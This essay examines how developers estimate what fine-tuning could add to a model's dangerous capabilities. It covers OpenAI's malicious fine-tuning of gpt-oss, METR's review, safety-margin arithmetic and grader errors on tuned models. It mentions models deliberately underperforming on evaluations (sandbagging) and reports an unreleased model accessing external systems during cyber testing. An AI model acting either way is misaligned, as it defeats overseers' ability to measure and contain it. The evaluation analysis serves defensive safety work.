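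The diagnosis fits the evidence, but the low score still isn't a firm upper limit. Many of these failures count as spurious under METR's classification, and Turtayev and colleagues fixed similar ones by redesigning the scaffold, though on much easier challenges. If the bottleneck is time management and tool use, a better scaffold might help gpt-oss more than further training.

The researchers acknowledge that their scaffold was simple. They cite earlier work in which an agent did better when it could delegate parts of a task to other agents and track its progress, but they did not test this design. However, RL on 264 challenges gave the model a strong incentive to manage its time better, and it mostly didn't learn to. Either the problem is hard to fix or the training set was too small and uniform. The set covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws.

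### Studies in which hacking training helped more

Other researchers have had more success fine-tuning weaker models. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on simulated records of solving capture-the-flag challenges, and scores rose by up to 13.1 percentage points. In a related project, CTF-Dojo, they trained models on only 486 successful attempts, and scores rose by up to 11.6 points.

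*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways an attacker could use eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI assumed. The methods include repeated attempts, longer runs, having the model revise its own prompt, and fine-tuning the model on its own successes. The paper reports that an attacker could improve an agent's performance on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to its starting score, without outside help.

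That figure is relative, so an agent that began at 50% would reach 70%. It also doesn't measure what fine-tuning adds, because repeated attempts and prompt revision leave the weights unchanged. Prompting and training draw on the same limited computing time, so training on a model's own successes helps an attacker only if it improves results more than spending those hours on more attempts or a better prompt.

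Weaker starting models probably explain much of the difference between these results and OpenAI's. A model with little practice at working as an agent can gain a lot from a few hundred good examples, because it learns to read command output, try another approach and submit the answer properly. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss most of this. Wallace and colleagues also used SFT on successful attempts and gained almost nothing, which supports this explanation.

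The measured gain from training also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a challenge from 30% to 60%. A test that allows one attempt shows a gain of 30 points. With 12 independent attempts, the untrained model would already succeed about 98.6% of the time, so the test shows a gain of barely one point. OpenAI's results count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so they barely show gains in reliability on challenges the model could already solve, though such gains could matter a lot to an attacker who gets only one chance.

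Difficulty is another possible reason. InterCode-CTF is at high-school level, and OpenAI stopped reporting results at that level because the challenges had become too easy to be informative. Training may help much more with easy challenges than with professional ones, because agents often fail the easy ones for silly reasons. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a weak and a strong model on the same material and test both on the same challenges, with one attempt and with many.

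### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the final experiments. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

METR counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented. OpenAI checked its ProtocolQA results more thoroughly, added training material that resembled the test, showed how one biology score changed with more computation, described the attacker it had in mind, and separated refusals from other failures. The ProtocolQA check was worthwhile because an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to retest them all.

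The sixth concerned what would count as High capability, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI explained why it included ProtocolQA but did not publish the score a model would need. When METR followed up, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

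The most serious criticism of the study is that its "not High" verdict seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA, a benchmark of 108 questions. METR points out that o3 had scored above expert baselines on the other three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The tuned gpt-oss scored 26 points below ProtocolQA's 54% baseline, so small errors would not have changed the result. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 54% was the threshold, or what would have happened if a model had passed ProtocolQA and failed another test.

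Another recommendation in the review process was to exclude ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined because removing it would have left a major gap. OpenAI's new TroubleshootingBench partly addresses the objection, and o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below the experts on it.

According to METR, the model card reports that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's own table add up to eight. The card's stated total covers all the reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations adopted, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR's table shows that OpenAI was more willing to improve its training than to add tests, implementing five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on further evaluations.

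METR's approval was also limited in scope. OpenAI restricted the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publishing it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

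### What the study could have missed

The experiments mostly measured what RL could bring out or strengthen, and Wallace and colleagues recognise that RL may not be the best way to increase knowledge. Many harmful capabilities depend on combining facts about the world. An attacker might gain more by continuing pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Neither these experiments nor the comparison with o4-mini tested that approach. The small gain from biology training is therefore decent evidence that gpt-oss had few skills left that were easy to elicit, but much weaker evidence about how much someone could teach it.

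OpenAI also assumed that the attacker works alone, which leaves out attackers who build on other groups' training. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. Someone without the start-up's expertise could continue from there at little cost. This case seems at least as realistic as an attacker with millions of dollars and a good RL team. Evaluators can't easily simulate it before release, because the useful training may come from many groups over several years.

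Wallace and colleagues also note that benchmark scores leave out other things that may affect how dangerous a model is, such as how easy it is to run and how often it makes things up. A model that usually gives excellent answers but is otherwise confidently wrong could mislead a novice who can't tell the difference, whatever its average score.

### How far the results still apply

The results date from August 2025, and the version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps them unchanged. In it, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the additional harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. That conclusion can remain true of gpt-oss while becoming less informative about newer open-weight models, which start from a higher level of capability.

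The comparison with o3 has become outdated faster. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it published the study. SecureBio has since measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about ten points above o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Showing today that a tuned open-weight model is weaker than the best closed model would not establish that it is below High, because the best closed model may itself be above that level.

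A more recent study of several open-weight models by RAND, an American research institute, found that their capabilities were quite close to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. If so, people with far less money than the attacker OpenAI imagined could remove a model's refusals, which produced the largest gain in OpenAI's study. The smaller gains from domain training are harder to generalize to newer models because they depend on how much relevant training the developer has already done. An attacker may gain more from a model that was trained less thoroughly than gpt-oss.

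## How evaluators allow for fine-tuning they have not done

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology and hacking because it was about to publish the weights, and anyone who downloaded them could do the same. A developer that keeps its weights private can spend less by testing a helpful-only model with good prompts and then adding a safety margin for what further training might have gained. Developers set this margin partly by guesswork, and the published rules give them a lot of freedom.

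### What the rules ask for

Most of the rules are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

OpenAI seems to have relaxed its own requirements on fine-tuning. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* grouped risks into categories partly because domain-specific fine-tuning or prompting might elicit more capability. When version 2 appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad of the update overall but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

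Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment and during development. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical, the level above, needs them even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or allow a safety margin by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a line in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how much to add to the measured result. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek,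 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a report from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that nine countries and the EU produced together. External validity means that test results also hold in real-world conditions. If those conditions include a thief who can fine-tune the weights, a score from a model that has not been fine-tuned arguably lacks external validity unless the evaluator makes some allowance for training.

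Practical guidance for evaluators is mostly about prompting. The International Network concentrates on prompts, model settings and grading. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives as examples better prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other, none of which changes the model's weights.

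METR's guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Companies now generally give commercial models this training before release, so evaluators rarely have to add it. But METR also counts a lack of domain knowledge as a real failure, and it wants evaluators to make a good-faith effort to fix such failures on a set of practice tasks before the final test.

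### What developers have done with closed models

Practice varies. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used a fine-tuned model, while SecureBio's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 relied on prompting alone.

A developer can also avoid estimating the gain from fine-tuning by treating an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe similar caution in biology, where several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the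 models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. CNA does not say whether OpenAI made the model by fine-tuning on hacking, by removing refusals or by both. Astra was already at the 'Critical' level, so the rating doesn't show what specialisation added.

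### How a safety margin works

METR (2024) gives two reasons for adding a margin. The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it if they steal the weights. In its simplest form the calculation is

conservative estimate = helpful-only score + expected gain from training + measurement error

Suppose a company has set a danger threshold of 60 on a biology test. Its helpful-only model scores 50 with good prompts. Domain training has raised the scores of comparable models by 4 to 8 points, and the measurement error is 5 points either way. Adding the midpoint of the training gain gives an estimate of 56 for a tuned version, which is under the threshold, so the model passes. Adding another 5 points for measurement error raises the estimate to 61, and the model fails. If the company also used the top of the range for the training gain, the estimate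 would be 63.

If the 5 points are a standard error and errors are normally distributed, an estimate of 56 means there is about a 21% chance that the tuned model's true score is 60 or more. That chance seems far too high if a score of 60 marks serious help with a biological weapon.

A company that sets the margin after seeing the score can change whether the model passes. If it decides that 4 points is the most realistic gain from fine-tuning, it adds 4 to the score of 50, plus 5 for error, and the model passes with a conservative estimate of 59. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the method before data collection, and the International Network considers it best practice. The company should write down the threshold, the expected gain and the allowance for error in advance, and ideally publish them.

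In this example, fine-tuning the model may be less useful than writing more questions. Training would replace the range of 4 to 8 with a measured result, but the new score would have its own error of 5 points. If the tuned model scored 56, adding that error would put the company back at 61. Cutting the error from 5 points to 3 would lower the estimate to 59, though it would take nearly three times as many questions. This reasoning assumes the other models are comparable. If this model had gone through much heavier data filtering, for example, the range of 4 to 8 might be badly wrong, and the company could find that out only by training it.

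### Where the size of the margin comes from

Estimates of the gain are much rougher than in the example. METR's 8-point improvement on GPT-4 in 2024 was the difference between two success rates, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably changed only a small part of the model. METR thought full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results.

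Some researchers express the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. Eli and Joel, writing on the Alignment Forum, define it as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. They describe their work as incomplete and reliant on guesswork. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would.

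An evaluator who knows how test scores rise with compute can convert this factor into points. If ten times the compute usually adds 6 points, a technique worth five times the compute adds about 4 points, and one worth twenty times adds about 8. The conversion is useful when nobody has tuned a comparable model. It is least reliable where domain training matters most, because a fine-tuning set can contain a fact that the model would not have learned from any amount of filtered pretraining data.

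METR's guidelines also let an evaluator allow for training by counting individual failures as successes, if they are of a kind the evaluator has decided not to fix. This gives a cautious figure without teaching the model anything hazardous. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the transcripts show that it failed 4 others because of formatting errors and 7 because it lacked a particular fact. Counting the formatting failures as successes gives 54, and also counting the failures from missing facts gives 61.

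That figure may be far too cautious, since models learn isolated facts slowly and training would probably not fix all seven failures. Calculating it also requires someone to work out why each attempt failed, which is easier with a hacking log than with a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test. But this method bases the allowance on the weaknesses of the model being tested, whereas a general margin relies on other models.

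The right allowance also depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. Evaluators estimating what someone with only a website login could do need to allow for better prompts but not for fine-tuning, while for a group capable of stealing the weights they need to allow for both.

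### Checking that the allowance is large enough

An evaluator who skips fine-tuning and adds too small a margin to the measured score will understate what someone who stole the model could get it to do. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a reference model with known abilities, such as GPT-4 when METR made the suggestion, and checking that the score looks reasonable. A password-locked model allows a harder check, because the procedure should give the same result whether or not the model is locked. METR recommends this but does not require it.

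METR also has evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. They don't have to prove that no such method exists. If another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, and METR accepts that nobody can rule this out in advance. Ideally, a second team would try to beat the score, and the evaluators would later compare their projection with what people achieved.

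The later comparison of projected and actual gains is probably the most useful of these checks. If every projected gain of 6 points turned out to be 12, the company would know to double its next margin. Without such a record, a company that declares its margin sufficient is mainly expressing confidence.

### When training makes the score too high

Fine-tuning the model creates the opposite risk, that its score may rise more than its skill. The International Network calls adjusting a model's prompts or settings on the same questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The same applies to fine-tuning on those questions.

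The network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. It calls these percentages a starting point and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

Tests of hazardous knowledge are often too small for this split. The Virology Capabilities Test has 107 text-only questions, so the split would leave only 21 to 32 for the final result. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be about 9 to 11 points, larger than the training gain in the invented example. It is better to train on material from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for testing, though someone has to produce that material.

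Keeping the training and test sets separate isn't enough if their questions are closely related. For instance, a random split of WMDP would divide some overlapping questions, which Deeb and Roger removed, between the two sets. Dividing the questions by subject, or testing the tuned model on a different kind of task, gives a better idea of whether the skill transfers.

METR's remedy for suspected overfitting is to also test a less-tuned version of the model. If that version does better on the final test, the extra training lowered the score. Training too closely on one set of tasks can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it.

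Memorised answers need separate treatment. METR advises developers to keep solutions out of all training data, and evaluators to exclude a task if memorisation has significantly raised the model's score on it. It asks for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution or a correct answer that follows poor reasoning, and does not accept a surprisingly high score as enough by itself. This restriction is sensible because a company could otherwise dismiss its most worrying results as memorisation.

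### When graders misread a tuned model

Training can also damage a model in ways that an automated grader misclassifies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data. The training sets included ARC, which has multiple-choice school science questions, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and judged the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content.

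The two Qwen models' harmfulness scores fluctuated widely after training on ARC or BoolQ. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had learned the short answer format too well. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the unsafe requests mostly with single characters, and Llama Guard classed many of those replies as unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone do harm, so these labels reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

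Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured coherence by how well GPT-2, a small, older language model, could predict the replies. As the replies became harder to predict, Llama Guard's average harmfulness rating rose. An evaluator who saw only the ratings might have concluded that training had made the model dangerous.

The study measured the safety of small models' answers, so its findings may not apply to a biology test on a large model, though the same mechanism could still distort the results. Training on multiple-choice biology questions might improve a model's accuracy but ruin its ability to write a protocol. A grader that looks for certain terms might then give credit to a confused answer, while a stricter one might give a low score that reflects the damage from training more than the model's knowledge.

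The researchers recommend tying fine-tuning to a capability with checkable answers, so that the evaluator can choose the training settings that most improve that capability. They also recommend measuring coherence alongside safety. GPT-2's predictions are only a rough measure of coherence, because a correct but highly technical answer could also be hard for GPT-2 to predict. The International Network advises checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. For fine-tuned models, that sample should include answers produced after the training, since a grader that worked well on the original model's answers may fail on the tuned model's.

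### Whether developers of closed models should do the training

The main argument for domain fine-tuning is that someone who stole the weights could do it, so the decision about how well to guard them has to account for what the model could do after fine-tuning. Developers also need fine-tuning results to set their margins. The gain of 4 to 8 points in the invented example is available only because someone tuned comparable models. If all developers relied on old results, their margins would gradually become less accurate for new models.

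Fine-tuning a closed model could also give early warning about open ones. Casper and colleagues consider tests of modified models necessary for judging the risks of open weights, and they cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If domain training makes a closed model much more dangerous today, the developers of open-weight models have some time to prepare.

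One argument against fine-tuning is the time it takes. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete its level of elicitation within a month, and serious domain training would add to that. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it releases models more often than before and needs evaluations that can keep pace. A month or more of extra work on every model would be hard to fit into that schedule.

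The more serious objection is that the experiment creates the kind of model the company is worried about. A thief who stole the tuned version would not have to find data and train the model. Training could even push a model over OpenAI's Critical threshold, which would require safeguards during development. Testing also carries risks. eWeek reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

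This objection is weaker in cybersecurity, where OpenAI already maintains a specialised model for paying customers and has to guard it anyway. A biology model tuned to help with weapons has no comparable legitimate customers, so nearly all the benefit of building one would have to come from what evaluators learn by testing it.

Domain training can change the decision about safeguards when a model scores a little below the threshold. If the threshold is 60, a model that scores 65 needs the safeguards whatever training would add, and one that scores 20 probably doesn't need them. Even when the score is just below the threshold, the company could apply the stronger safeguards without training the model. Training makes most sense when those safeguards would be expensive and the margin added for untested fine-tuning is the only reason to apply them. For other releases, a company could occasionally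 fine-tune an older or smaller model and use the measured gain to update its margins. It would then have a less dangerous model to guard.
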